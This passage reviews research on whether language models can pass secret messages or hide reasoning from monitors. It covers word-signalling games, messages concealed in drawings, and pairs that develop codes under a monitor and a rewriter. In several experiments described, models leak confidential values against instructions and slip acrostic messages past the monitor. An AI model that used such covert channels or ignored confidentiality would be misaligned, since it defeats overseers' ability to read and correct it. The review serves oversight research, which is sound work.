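The same signals can mislead a receiver. In another test, the sender had to make the receiver choose the wrong word, while the receiver still tried to find the right one. Shirnin and Kudelya used 30 word pairs and counted a success only if the receiver was wrong on both passes.

Gemini 3.1 Pro misled its copy on 77% of pairs when it could write freely and on all 30 when it had to conceal its signal. The constraint seems to have helped by keeping the model to one method. In the ordinary free game, Gemini had usually announced the target, but when it was trying to mislead, it did not consistently announce the wrong word. Under concealment, it used its usual signals with the two words swapped. Qwen 3.6 Plus also misled its copy on 77% of pairs when it could write freely, but on only 40% after filtering. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell from 47% to 23%, about what guessing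 would give.

Shirnin and Kudelya point out that a sender that can direct its copy to either word can also direct it to the wrong one. The result does show that the receiver cannot authenticate a signal. The receiver can use a shared habit to read a message but not to judge whether to believe it, so anyone else who learned the habit could plant false messages.

### Codes read across model families

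If shared weights supply the code, a receiver from another model family should do worse. Shirnin and Kudelya tested this on the same 30 pairs. The senders did not know that another company's model would read their descriptions. The table gives the filtered scores for the six mixed pairings.

| Sender | Receiver | Filtered score |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | gpt-oss-120b | 70% |
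| gpt-oss-120b | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 67% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | gpt-oss-120b | 40% |

Five of these scores are well above chance. The sixth, 40%, is 12 successes out of 30, and random guessing would do at least that well about 5% of the time. Models from different companies therefore share some conventions for marking a target, probably because they were trained on much of the same text.

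How much better the models do with their own copies is harder to determine. The 30 pairs were ones on which all three models had already succeeded with copies of themselves, so the score for same-model pairs is 100% by construction. Some of those successes may have been luck. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 37% on the full set. It would get the same score if it produced a readable signal for only 16% of the set and its receiver guessed on the rest, and more than half of its successes would then be lucky guesses. Another model reading the texts from those successes would fail on many of them even if it shared Qwen's code perfectly.

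Luck can explain much less of the drop for Gemini, which succeeded on 92% of the full set. gpt-oss-120b decoded Gemini's signals only 70% of the time and Qwen only 53%, so these receivers either looked for a different kind of signal or were worse at finding the one Gemini used. Rerunning the same-model pairs on the 30 word pairs would have made the comparison fairer.

Other experiments also find that models coordinate better with their own copies. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) describes minimal games by Hayler and colleagues in which frontier agents coordinated well with copies of their own model and poorly across models. When Tan and colleagues mixed Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Google's Gemma 3 27B in their page-title game, copies most often chose the same titles as other copies of their own model. The mixed groups shared fewer answers than the results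 for each model alone would predict. In these games, though, each agent must match its partner's choice without seeing it, whereas the receiver of a coded message can study it for clues.

### Messages hidden in drawings

*How does Fable 5.1 hide messages in images?* (Kezin, 13ryanC and colleagues, 2026) shows how much those clues can help. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 draws by writing code that sets the exact size, position and colour of each shape. The researchers gave it 50 short messages to hide in ordinary-looking pictures and let it choose the method. They then showed each picture, without its code, to a fresh copy of Fable and asked whether it contained a message and, if so, what the message was.

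Fable's choices were repetitive. In 33 of the 50 pictures it hid the message in the heights of a row of similar objects, and 23 of those pictures showed a city skyline at night. It used only five kinds of scheme across the whole set, all with a separate visual element for each letter. If the fresh copy had guessed heights every time before seeing the picture, it would have been right about the kind of scheme 66% of the time.

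The fresh copy read 39 of the 50 messages (78%) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read 44 (88%), according to Dellinger (2026) in *Anthropic's AI Hid a Secret Message in the Stars*. The experimenters had told both models to look for a hidden message and had let them use Python to analyse the pictures. Both results are far above chance, because guessing an entire phrase would almost never succeed.

Shared weights do not easily explain Astra's result. Astra tended to use different kinds of scheme when it hid messages itself, so it probably would not have used the code it was reading. The five-message difference is too small to show that Astra is the better reader, but the result makes it unlikely that copies of Fable have privileged access to Fable's code. Astra, an outsider, gained at least as much from the pictures as the intended reader did, so the steganographic gap is zero or slightly negative.

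Astra could succeed because a correctly decoded phrase is easy to recognize. A receiver can try one scheme after another, and nearly all the wrong ones will produce gibberish, so it can be confident in a scheme that yields a sensible English phrase. This doesn't work in the word game, where every possible reading names one of the two words and none looks like a mistake. A long message therefore needs less prior agreement than a short one.

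In earlier experiments, o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, chose its own method of hiding a short message. The sender and receiver shared a list of numbers to use as a key. DeepSeek and Gemini models could read o3-mini's messages as well as o3-mini could. Receivers often tried different methods until an intelligible message appeared.

The researchers also divided the task into steps to see where models failed. Without tools for running code, o3-mini often made simple calculation mistakes while encoding. It also frequently ignored the key and used a scheme that anyone could reverse. Receivers rarely made mistakes once they had identified the method. The researchers expected access to a computer to prevent many of the calculation mistakes, and Fable's drawings, which the model specifies in code, are consistent with this. But Fable's schemes, like many of o3-mini's, used nothing that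 only the intended reader knew.

### A partner's first guess is also a detector's

If two models haven't agreed on a code, the receiver has to guess it, and whatever helps the receiver guess may also help a monitor. Suppose the receiver tries the first ten schemes that occur to it and finds the right one 80% of the time. A monitor running the same model with the same instructions will also find it 80% of the time. A secret key shared with the sender would give the receiver an advantage over the monitor.

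In the word game, a second copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro with the receiver's instructions would make a good monitor for learning the secret, because it would name the target about as often as the receiver did. Even a monitor built on gpt-oss-120b would probably recover some of Gemini's signals, judging by the 70% it achieved on the selected pairs. The signals that other model families read most easily may also be the easiest to notice. The inspector reduced gpt-oss-120b's successes more than any other model's, and the other families read gpt-oss-120b's signals best. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from three senders and 30 pairs.

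A receiver that can decode a signal can't necessarily tell whether there is one. The receiver in the word game always names a word, and would do so even if the sender had written two innocent descriptions, so a monitor that used it as an alarm would flag everything. Shirnin and Kudelya would have needed to include innocent descriptions and measure the false alarm rate to find out how well such a monitor could work. Fable's drawings are easier to monitor, because an innocent skyline is very unlikely to spell out a sentence under any scheme that a monitor would try.

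A receiver may also expect a signal in a particular text and focus on it, while a monitor may have to search thousands of innocent ones. Dellinger reports that one user had to give Fable and Astra quite leading prompts before they identified the message in the study's example picture. Needing such prompts is equally a problem for monitors and receivers that have no specific reason to suspect a message. Shirnin and Kudelya's failed trials with unwarned receivers are consistent with this. Outside an experiment, something would have to prompt the receiver to search.

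The pair can regain some privacy if its shared habits are unusual. In the earlier experiments, the researchers also had models choose their own keys from a broad category. Copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 could read about half of the messages that GPT-4.1 had encoded correctly, and other models could read fewer. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on phrases about one member of the category, which made it more likely to choose that member as its key. After that, no other model could read its messages. The preference worked like a password stored in the weights, although the training hadn't taught the model a code.

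As companies train their models more differently, copies of one model may acquire more preferences that other models don't share. An outside auditor who checks their messages with a different model could then miss codes that the copies would guess. The developer has an advantage because it can use the same model as the monitor and ask it what code a copy would have tried first.

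## Can models develop a code by working together under a monitor?

Two models that don't already tend to use the same code may develop one if they work together repeatedly and get feedback on their results. Dineen and colleagues tested this in two studies. In both, the sender was given one of four possible secret values and told to keep it confidential, but the team scored a point only when the receiver acted on the right value. The sender picked one of four ready-made sentences in the first study and wrote its own messages under a monitor in the second.

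### Learning from right and wrong

The first study was the four-sentence game described earlier. The sender saw a short inspection report, a confidential record containing one of four numbers, and four accurate summaries of the report in shuffled order. It chose one summary, and the receiver read it and picked one of four actions. After each round, both models saw whether the team had scored, but the sender did not see the receiver's choice and the receiver did not see the right answer.

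Nine pairings of models each played 15 games of 24 rounds, with no monitor. Six finished above the 25% expected from guessing, and GPT-5.6 Sol paired with itself reached 95%. Dineen and colleagues left out two further pairings because the receiver answered none of the test questions.

The receiver's instructions did not mention a secret, but the receiver had many rounds and a score to learn from, unlike the unwarned receivers in Shirnin and Kudelya's informal trials. If it scored with one sentence and failed with another, the difference could indicate that the choice of sentence carried information.

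A receiver needs at least five yes-or-no answers to identify one of the 24 possible codes, because four answers can distinguish only 16 cases. Dineen and colleagues calculated how quickly a receiver could learn the code with each of two simple strategies if the sender never changed it.

The simpler strategy is the trial and error described earlier, with each sentence learned separately. If a sentence has already come up n times, the receiver will be right the next time with probability (n + 1)/4, up to a maximum of 1. Averaged over how often each sentence appears, accuracy is 50% after four rounds, 71% after eight and 99% after 24. The better strategy also uses the fact that no two sentences share a value. The receiver keeps a list of all the codes that fit the results so far and guesses the most common value among them for the current sentence. Accuracy is then 71% after four rounds and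 97% after eight.

The models learned more slowly than either strategy. In a separate set of 20 games, pairs of Sol were at 54% after eight rounds, but their task was harder because the sender could change the code and the receiver did not know one existed. Suppose the sender uses sentence 1 for value A and the receiver guesses B. The receiver can rule out B for sentence 1, but that knowledge is out of date if the sender responds by moving A to sentence 3. The pair makes progress only if at least one of them keeps the same mapping between sentences and values.

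A receiver doesn't need much ingenuity to learn the sender's code. In 30 games with Claude Sonnet 5 as sender and Sol as receiver, the receiver's final accuracy was 65%. A program got 61% on the same messages by looking up which guess had most often scored with each sentence in the receiver's own history, so Sol may have been doing little more than that.

A focal point did not explain the result either. Dineen and colleagues had a fixed sender use either the code that models tended to favour or one that went against their expectations. With sentences that had an obvious natural order, a Sol receiver averaged 96% over the first four rounds with the favoured code and 34% with the other. With the inspection sentences from the main study, the two codes did about equally well, at 48% and 49%.

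### Removing the feedback or the history

The pairs failed without true scores, as we would expect if they were learning from them. Accuracy for the pairing of Sonnet 5 with Sol fell from 65% to 25% when neither model received a score. In another 30 games, the researchers replaced each score with one drawn at random from earlier rounds of the same game, so the models still received points but could not tell what had earned them. Accuracy in those games was 24%, compared with 53% in matching games with true scores.

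Wiping one model's memory of earlier rounds was nearly as damaging:

| Memory kept | Sonnet 5 to Sol | Sol to Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 49% | 95% |
| Receiver only | 25% | 39% |
| Sender only | 25% | 25% |

How the sender chose summaries explains the 39%. A Sol sender without a memory usually chose the summary whose position in the list matched the secret number. The list was shuffled every time, so the receiver could learn nothing from the wording unless the number was zero. For zero, the sender picked the same summary in 79 of 80 tests. A receiver that knew this summary meant zero, and guessed among the other three values whenever it saw a different one, would be right about 44% of the time.

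That sender's choices depended on the secret number because it had to choose something and could see the number, not because it was being devious. With a memory, it could also see which sentences had scored for each value and choose them again, which is enough to stabilise a code even if the sender has no plan.

Learning also depended on which model wrote and which one read. When Sol wrote and Sonnet 5 read, accuracy was exactly 25% in all 30 games, which is what a receiver gets by giving the same answer every time. Sonnet apparently did not learn to read a signal, even though it could send a readable one when it was the writer.

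Sonnet and Sol scored 65%, 53% and 49% in three repeats of the same setup, with 30 games each. Because repeats vary this much, a gap of 10 or 15 points between two pairings in the 15-game comparison may be chance. Sol's 95% is much too far above guessing to be explained by chance.

### Writing under a monitor

In the second study, the sender worked for a security company that was investigating an incident for a customer. Only the sender knew which of four network connections was malicious, and it was not allowed to disclose this. It had to summarise an approved public report for the customer's agent, which then chose a connection to block. The team scored if the agent blocked the malicious one.

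The public report never changed. Each message had to be a single sentence of 12 to 20 words, and a program rejected any that contained digits or words from a prohibited list. A monitor, which had no access to the secret or the earlier messages, then compared the message with the report. Its instructions were to block disclosures, signs of a code, recommendations and anything the report did not support, and a blocked message scored zero.

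The sender got more feedback than in the first study. The receiver still learned only whether it had been right, but the sender also saw which connection the receiver had blocked. After a failure, the blocked connection showed how the receiver had interpreted the sender's wording, so the sender could adopt that interpretation.

Five senders each played ten games of 60 rounds with a Sol receiver, and each game ended with 16 test messages. Sol was the most successful sender. The monitor passed all 160 of Sol's test messages, and the receiver identified the connection from 158 of them (98.8%), so it got at least 14 of the 16 right in every game.

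The three OpenAI senders come from one family. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes Sol as the flagship, Terra as a capable lower-cost option and Luna as the fastest and cheapest. Terra did nearly as well as Sol. The receiver was right on 96% of a subset of 228 final messages from the two senders, which Dineen and colleagues say is close to its accuracy on all 320. Since a blocked message counts as a failure, the monitor must have passed nearly all of Terra's messages too. Of Luna's messages, 94% were delivered, but the receiver was right only 22% of the time.

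Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had a recovery accuracy of 36.9%, or 59 right answers out of 160. This average is a poor summary of its games. Opus and the receiver established communication in three of ten games, each of which required at least ten right answers. Those three games therefore account for at least 30 of the 59, and the other seven averaged at most 26%. In one of the three successes, Opus used the letter pattern that the receiver could mostly read without any history, so learning contributed little to that result. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 4%, mainly because the monitor rejected 90% of its final messages.

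Choosing among innocent sentences and writing them under inspection are evidently different skills, and Sonnet did better at choosing. As a sender in the first study, it picked from ready-made sentences that could not be blocked, and it passed its secret to Sol about half the time or more. When it had to write its own sentences, it rarely produced one that the monitor would accept.

### What the receiver remembers

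When Dineen and colleagues showed the receiver the same final messages from Sol without its history, its accuracy fell from 98.8% to 26%. The messages for different connections differed only in small choices of phrasing, such as the order in which they mentioned the same facts. Such a choice comes to indicate a particular connection only because it happened to be followed by success in earlier rounds.

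Once the code works, those rounds are very easy to learn from. Each success pairs a message with the connection that the receiver blocked, and the score confirms that the pairing was right. The receiver then only needs to find the past message that most resembles the new one and block the same connection. This also explains why the last 8 or 16 of the 60 rounds were enough history, since eight rounds contain two examples of each connection on average.

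Letting the sender write freely could have made this kind of learning impossible. If the sender had never repeated itself, feedback on one message would not have helped the receiver interpret the next. Dineen and colleagues calculate that with a trillion equally likely messages, a pair learning each one separately by trial and error would still be at 25% after 24 rounds. The pairs did better because the sender used a narrow range of phrasings, and the receiver could treat similar messages as equivalent.

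Other research suggests that memory matters more than the number of available signals. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) told pairs of GPT-5.4-mini to invent an open code for eight objects over 200 rounds. The receiver always chose among four of the objects, so chance accuracy was also 25% here. Pairs that remembered only their last 20 exchanges were right 66% of the time in the final 50 rounds, while pairs that could also consult a shared table of what had worked reached 83%. Each setup had only three runs. These agents learned the correct answer after every round, so they could work out what a signal meant from a single failure. Dineen and colleagues' receivers could rule out only one possibility after a failure, which makes Sol's result more impressive, although Sol is also a much stronger model.

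A stricter monitor could have blocked some of the messages for breaking the rules, but the leak did not depend on those messages. Of the 320 final messages from Sol and Terra, 42 stated that staff were already examining the logs, which was not in the report, and 48 made additions that less clearly broke the rules. In four messages, the first letters of the opening words spelled the name of the connection. The monitor let these through, and it did not have the names of the four connections. Excluding all of these messages leaves 228. The receiver identified the connection from 220 of them with its history and from 63 without it.

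### Rewriting the messages

If the code lies in the phrasing, an active warden who rewrites each message should be able to destroy it. Dineen and colleagues tried this with a separate copy of Sol, which saw only the public report and the message and had to express the same facts in different words. They first had it rewrite the final messages from the ten Sol games, where the codes were already established, while the receiver kept its original history. The receiver's right answers fell from 158 out of 160 to 72 (45%), and the fall was statistically significant in nine of the ten games.

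Guessing would have produced about 40 right answers, so part of the signal survived. A rewriter that works sentence by sentence often keeps some feature of the original, such as which fact comes first or how much detail each gets, and a receiver can learn to rely on that feature.

Three more games gave the models that chance by rewriting every message from the first round on, without either model knowing. The researchers matched each game with an unrewritten one that used the same sequence of secrets. All three rewritten games were behind their matched games after 20 rounds, but by round 60 they had reached 12, 14 and 14 right answers out of 16, compared with 16 in every unrewritten game. The receiver again did far worse without its history, getting 2, 0 and 6 right.

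The sender did not need to know what the rewriter did, because its scores already reflected the rewriting. It succeeded when its phrasings stayed distinct and failed when the rewriter turned them into the same sentence. A defence that looks effective against an existing code may therefore do much less against a pair that developed its code with that defence in place. Mathew and colleagues had already found that codes which arise under optimisation can survive rewording, but here the models' parameters stayed fixed.

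Three games is a small sample, and the rewriter also made factual mistakes. In 45 of the 160 rewrites of established codes, it described logs that were available or awaiting review as under active review. It made 74 such changes in the three games with rewriting throughout. These mistakes would have misinformed a customer reading the updates, which is itself a drawback of the defence.

The mistakes also make the result harder to interpret. If the rewriter adds a false claim to some phrasings and not to others, the claim can become the signal. Dineen and colleagues therefore looked for final messages in which both versions kept to the report and stated the same facts. Among the established codes, 28 messages qualified, and the receiver's correct answers fell from 28 to 12, about the same drop as in the full set.

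In the games with rewriting throughout, only 10 of the 48 final messages qualified. The receiver was right on nine of these, but it was also right on six when a standard reply replaced the message. With only ten messages, that difference could easily be chance. The three games are good evidence that a pair can learn through this rewriter, mistakes included, but weak evidence that a pair could learn through an accurate one.

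### Ten games in one scenario

The 98.8% comes from 160 test messages, but messages from the same game are not independent. A pair with a working code will get nearly all of its 16 messages right, while a pair without one will get only about four right by luck. The number of games is therefore a better measure of the amount of evidence. For ten successes in ten games, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate extends down to 69%. For Opus's three in ten, it runs from 7% to 65%.

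Those intervals cover only repeats of the same scenario, with one report, one set of four connections and one set of instructions. In an earlier study by the same researchers, pairs of Sol also had to keep a record confidential while writing summaries, but only 2 games in 20 produced a code, which shows how much these details can matter. The researchers used that study as the starting point for the security scenario, so the headline result comes from a setting they developed after most games in an earlier one had failed. This doesn't make the result wrong, but it does make 98.8% a poor estimate of how often two agents in another workplace would develop a code.

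The task was also easier because there were only four possible secrets. With K secrets and a fixed code of K sentences, trial and error leads to K(K − 1)/2 mistakes on average, or 6 for four secrets, 120 for 16 and 2,016 for 64.

Dineen and colleagues tested these larger numbers of secrets with a fixed sender and openly allowed the models to signal. When the code followed the natural order of the sentences, a Sol receiver scored above 90% before receiving any feedback. When the order was shifted, the average score with 16 secrets rose from 3% to 69% over 24 rounds. Learning each signal separately by trial and error could have reached at most 16%, so the receiver must have spotted the pattern in some games. With 64 secrets, the average rose only from 0% to 3%. One bit of feedback per round is too little to teach a large code from nothing, unless the code has a pattern that the receiver can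 extend. However, a sender could split a long secret into parts and send each with a four-way code.

The monitor was the other condition that favored the models. It judged each message without the history that gave the message its meaning, so it was in roughly the same position as the receiver whose memory the researchers had wiped. Its failure is weak evidence about how monitors that can see earlier rounds would perform.

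### Ability, obedience or an unintended leak

When a test rewards recovery of a secret but forbids disclosing it, the score depends on both whether the sender can develop a code and whether it lets the secret affect its messages despite the instruction. A low score may mean that the sender tried and failed, or that it obeyed the instruction.

Putting a goal in conflict with a rule is a recognised kind of test. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) examines agents that understand a rule but break it because doing so improves their score. The shared reward in Dineen and colleagues' experiment is essential for testing obedience, but it is a serious limitation for testing what models do without such pressure, since the team could beat guessing only by leaking.

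Claude Opus 5 is the hardest sender to judge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model calls it the company's most aligned to date on an automated audit of its behaviour. That is equally consistent with Opus usually keeping the secret and with Opus struggling to find a code. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 is more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, although it rarely does so. Sol's readiness to leak is consistent with that report, but coding tasks are very different from this game.

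A cleaner test would give the same sender the same task with and without permission to signal. The closest available comparison is in the earlier studies by Dineen and colleagues. When the instructions allowed Sol to let the secret influence its wording, all seven games produced a code, even though a monitor had orders to block disclosures. Only 2 of 20 games did when the record was confidential. Sol's obedience to the confidentiality rule may explain only part of this gap, because the public report, the monitor and the sender's feedback also changed.

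A model might also leak a secret without disobeying its instructions or improvising a code. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to hint at it and had them write a story. A second model saw two stories and chose which one matched a given word. It was right up to 79% of the time, against 50% for guessing, although the word never appeared in the stories. The secret had influenced their setting and imagery. When told to avoid any association with the word, most of the models wrote stories conspicuously unlike it, which also revealed information about it. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, likewise found that models' ordinary outputs carry traces of secrets they correctly refuse to state.

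On this account, the secret slightly alters the sender's phrasing from the first round, and the receiver gradually learns to read the traces. Two findings count against this as a full explanation. First, Holtzman and West found that the leakage disappeared in jokes of about 12 words, close to the length of the incident updates, though a model has less reason to vary a joke's wording if it repeats a stock one. The second finding is more direct. In the sentence game, wiping the sender's memory cut the accuracy of Sol pairs from 95% to 39%. Unintended traces shouldn't depend on that memory, so most of the pairs' success came from the sender adjusting to what worked. The researchers did not report the same test for the incident updates, where the sender had far more freedom and unintended traces had more room to appear.

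## Can a model hide its own reasoning inside ordinary text?

The senders in these experiments knew their secret before they started writing. A model that hides its reasoning has to find the answer as it writes, concealing the steps in text that appears to be about something else. In tests of models released up to late 2025, the best model could hide a short count, but none could work through a mathematics problem this way.

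### Why it is harder than passing a message

A language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token it writes. Information passes through the network's layers in order, so the model can run out of layers on a problem with many steps that each depend on the one before. A chain of thought gets around this limit because the model can write down an intermediate result, read it back and start the next step from the first layer. To hide its reasoning, the model has to write these results in a form that it can read back but a monitor can't recognise.

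Suppose a model has to keep a running total of ten prices while appearing to write about gardening. For each price, it must recover the last total from its own sentences, add the price, convert the new total into the code, and find words that carry the code and still make sense in the paragraph. If recovering, adding and converting each succeed 95% of the time, the model will handle one price correctly 86% of the time and all ten only 21% of the time. At 99% each, it will handle all ten correctly 74% of the time. A model that reasons openly can notice a mistake and correct it, but this model would also have to hide the correction.

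The hidden steps also require a lot of text. If each sentence carries one digit, a model needs 30 sentences about gardening to hide ten three-digit totals. A sender passing on one of four secrets has to convey only two bits.

A model hiding its own reasoning doesn't need to agree on a code with a partner, but that helps little if it can't use the code and solve a problem at the same time. *Investigating Encoded Reasoning in LLMs* describes tests in which models had to reason in an unusual form. The paper's tentative explanation is that fitting the reasoning to the form competes for computation with solving the problem, and that unfamiliar forms make this worse. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (2026) also reports that models have trouble controlling how they write their reasoning.

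### Counting in hidden text

The broadest test of this ability is *NEST* (Nascent Encoded Steganographic Thoughts, February 2026). Karpov gave 28 models, from older generations to the leading ones of the time, a hidden task and a scheme that used a letter pattern to conceal their work in a harmless text.

Karpov measured how often a model refused, how accurately its text followed the scheme, whether it got the hidden task right, and whether a monitor missed the hidden content. A model can do well on some of these measures and still fail to hide its reasoning. For example, it might encode a wrong answer perfectly, or produce the right answer in a text that any reader would find strange.

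In fewer than 1% of cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote a text that seemed to refuse the request but still followed the scheme. An experimenter who read only its surface meaning would record a refusal and miss the hidden message.

In the simplest task, the model had to count in the hidden text. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did well on short sequences and badly on long ones:

| Length of hidden sequence | Numbers correct |
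|---|---|
| 4 digits | 92% |
| 8 digits | 78% |
| 16 digits | 29% |

Opus never got a whole 16-digit sequence right. Its accuracy fell more steeply than we would expect if mistakes simply accumulated. Suppose Opus had the same chance of a first mistake at every position and got everything after that mistake wrong. To average 92% over four positions, it would need to get each new position right about 96.7% of the time. It would then average 86% over eight positions and 76% over 16, and would complete 58% of the longest sequences perfectly. The actual results were much worse, so each position must have become harder as the sequence grew.

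One possible reason is that the text ended too soon, which was GPT-5.4-mini's main problem when Tailor and colleagues gave it a code that needed many sentences. Another is that the model lost its place. Karpov points out that it has to decode the current number, increase it, and work out whether the next digit belongs to that number or the following one.

Counting also requires very little reasoning, since anyone who knows the first number can predict the rest. Karpov suggests that a model may work out the whole sequence and its letters before it starts writing, then copy the letters into the text. The text would then carry a finished message, as in the earlier experiments, and the model would not be using it to think. This would fit the sharp drop at 16 digits if the model can prepare only a limited amount in advance.

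Karpov proposes checking which earlier parts of the text the model draws on as it writes each hidden letter. A simpler check would be to change one hidden number partway through and let the model continue. If the model is reading its own hidden text, it should continue counting from the changed number, but if it prepared the sequence beforehand, it should continue the original sequence.

Karpov supplied the scheme, so the results show how well models can execute a code but not whether they can invent one. The results also don't set a firm upper limit on how well models can hide reasoning, since a model might find a scheme that suits it better than a letter pattern. The newest models tested, such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are about a year old.

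### Mathematics and the problem of unwritten reasoning

Mathematics problems are a better test because the model can't solve them by reciting a familiar sequence. In Karpov's mathematics test, none of 83 trials produced working hidden reasoning. If models succeeded 5% of the time, 83 independent trials would all fail only about 1% of the time. It is therefore very unlikely that models like these succeed often, but the test can't rule out occasional success.

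The number of correct answers would not have settled whether the model was hiding reasoning in its text, because models can solve many problems without writing out any steps. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) gave models arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations on whole numbers between −99 and 99, and required an immediate answer with no written reasoning. Opus 4.5 was right 47% of the time. If Karpov's problems had been equally easy for it, Opus would have answered about 39 of 83 correctly with no hidden steps in its cover text.

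This score is the direct-answer baseline, which measures how much the model can do while computing a single token. Hidden reasoning should raise accuracy above it. But a higher score isn't enough to prove hidden reasoning, because processing more text can help a model even if the text is unrelated to the problem.

Researchers measure this second effect by placing filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, between the problem and the answer. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau et al., 2024) showed that models could learn to use dots in place of a chain of thought on some artificial tasks, though only with special training. The paper warned that models might do computation increasingly detached from the reasoning they write.

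Greenblatt found that several newer models benefit from filler without any such training. He also tried repeating the problem several times before asking for the answer:

| Model | Direct answer | With filler | With repeated problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 32% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 59% | 60% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 26% | 33% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 17% | 18% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16% | 14% | 14% |

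Suppose Opus wrote a cover text about gardening in a test of hidden reasoning and then got 58% of the arithmetic problems right. That would be 11 points better than when it answers directly, but counting to 100 first improves its score just as much. Only a score clearly above 60% would suggest that the content of the text was helping.

Comparing a cover text only with filler can make the text look more useful than it is. Filler cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53% to 32%, so a useless cover text that left accuracy at 53% would appear to add 21 points. A cover text that mentioned the numbers in the problem might help in the same way as repeating the problem, without containing any hidden steps. The fairest comparison is therefore with whichever baseline gives the highest score.

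The best amount of filler also varies. Opus's accuracy rose from 47% to 59% when Greenblatt used the numbers up to 100 as filler, but was only about 56% with the numbers up to 1,000. The kind of filler mattered less. On 907 fairly easy competition problems, Opus scored 45% without filler and 50% or 51% with counting, dots or placeholder Latin.

With ordinary written reasoning, Opus solved 91% of those competition problems. The gap between 51% and 91% consists of problems that the model can solve with written reasoning but not with filler, so hidden reasoning could be easiest to detect there. If a hidden chain of thought worked as well as a visible one, it would close nearly all of this gap. An experimenter could select these problems beforehand to avoid counting successes that need no hidden steps.

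This is why Karpov compared hidden reasoning with plain reasoning and with filler. A model that beats every baseline would still need one more test, in which the experimenter could change a hidden intermediate result and ask the model to finish. If the final answer changed to match, the model must have been using the hidden result. Dineen and colleagues applied the same idea when they swapped messages to check whether a receiver was reading the sender's code.

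### What a model can do with filler

Filler, such as a row of dots, lets a model work on several parts of a problem at once. It doesn't allow a longer chain of steps, because the model can't write down a result and return to the first layer with it. In the gardening example, the model might add several pairs of prices at once, but it would need further layers to add those sums together.

Greenblatt's estimates suggest that the benefit is modest. With filler or repetition, models that can make full use of it can solve competition problems that would take a good high-school competitor about 1.3 times as long as the ones they can solve without it. He had Opus 4.5 estimate these times, so the figure is rough.

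In an April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic similarly concludes that the model can get limited help from filler, almost all of it from calculations done in parallel. Anthropic considers this much weaker than reasoning through the content of a text. Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that unwritten reasoning improves as base models get better, so experimenters need to measure the baselines again for each new model.

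*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) examines how two models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, process filler during tasks that involve retrieving facts, combining numbers and manipulating strings of text. When the researchers copied a model's stored internal state at the filler positions from one problem into another, the model's answers switched accordingly. The filler positions must therefore have held information that the model used, even though the filler itself was meaningless.

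DeepSeek V3 gained nothing measurable from filler in Greenblatt's arithmetic test but succeeded here, so the effect of filler depends on the task. A baseline measured on arithmetic may be too low for a test in which the model must combine facts.

This kind of reasoning is even harder for a text-only monitor to catch than a code, because the dots contain nothing to decode. But a developer with access to the model's internal state can recover some of it. *Reading Between the Dots* found that the models used the filler positions in a structured, traceable way.

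### Reasoning in ciphers

Hiding reasoning would be easier for a model if the text didn't have to look innocent. Guo, Sleight and Roger tested this easier case in *All Code, No Thought* (October 2025). They prompted and fine-tuned up to ten models to reason in each of 28 ciphers, which included ways of encrypting, translating and compressing text, and measured how many mathematics problems the models solved.

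The models could often translate a cipher accurately into English, but they became much worse at mathematics when they had to reason in the cipher. Even the leading models struggled with obscure ciphers, although they could reason accurately in well-known ones. Accuracy was higher for ciphers that appear more often in training text. Extra training on a cipher improved accuracy only slowly.

This suggests that a model can know a code well enough to translate it and still have trouble reasoning in it. Translating only requires converting existing text, while reasoning requires the model to write each new step in the cipher and then use that ciphered text to work out the next one.

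The difference between translating a cipher and reasoning in it favours the monitor, which only needs to translate. A monitor as capable as the model it watches may be able to read a cipher that the model can hardly use. The ciphers that are easiest to reason in are also the ones a monitor is most likely to have seen in training. A code the model learned privately would remove this advantage, but Guo, Sleight and Roger's training results suggest that learning to reason in one would take a lot of practice.

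Their experiment leaves out the most difficult part of steganography, which is making the text look innocent. Having to write sensible text about gardening at the same time should make the mathematics even harder, which is consistent with the failures in *NEST*. Other prompted tests in 2025 also found that models could do some simple reasoning in encoded form but could rarely hide it in a cover text without a monitor detecting it.

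Reasoning can still help when it is written in an unusual form, however. *Investigating Encoded Reasoning in LLMs* reports that models did better with constrained reasoning than with none. Few transcripts contained recognisable steps translated into the required form, and there was little sign that these led to more correct answers than transcripts that looked meaningless, so the extra text may have worked partly as filler.

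### Looking for hidden reasoning without asking for it

The experiments with ciphers and letter patterns show what models can do when told to hide their reasoning. The results can underestimate this ability if the instructions are poor or if a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. The experiments also don't show whether models already hide anything in their normal chains of thought.

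*Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects* (Shiromani and colleagues, December 2026) instead looks for signs of the ability in transfer learning, where training on one task changes performance on another, much as learning Spanish can help someone learn Italian. Transfer could reveal that two tasks depend on the same skill, even if a model performs poorly when asked to use that skill directly. But training might also improve a model's unwritten reasoning or its general ability to follow a format. A transfer effect would be evidence of hidden reasoning only if it were larger than these improvements could explain, so the direct-answer and filler baselines are needed here too.

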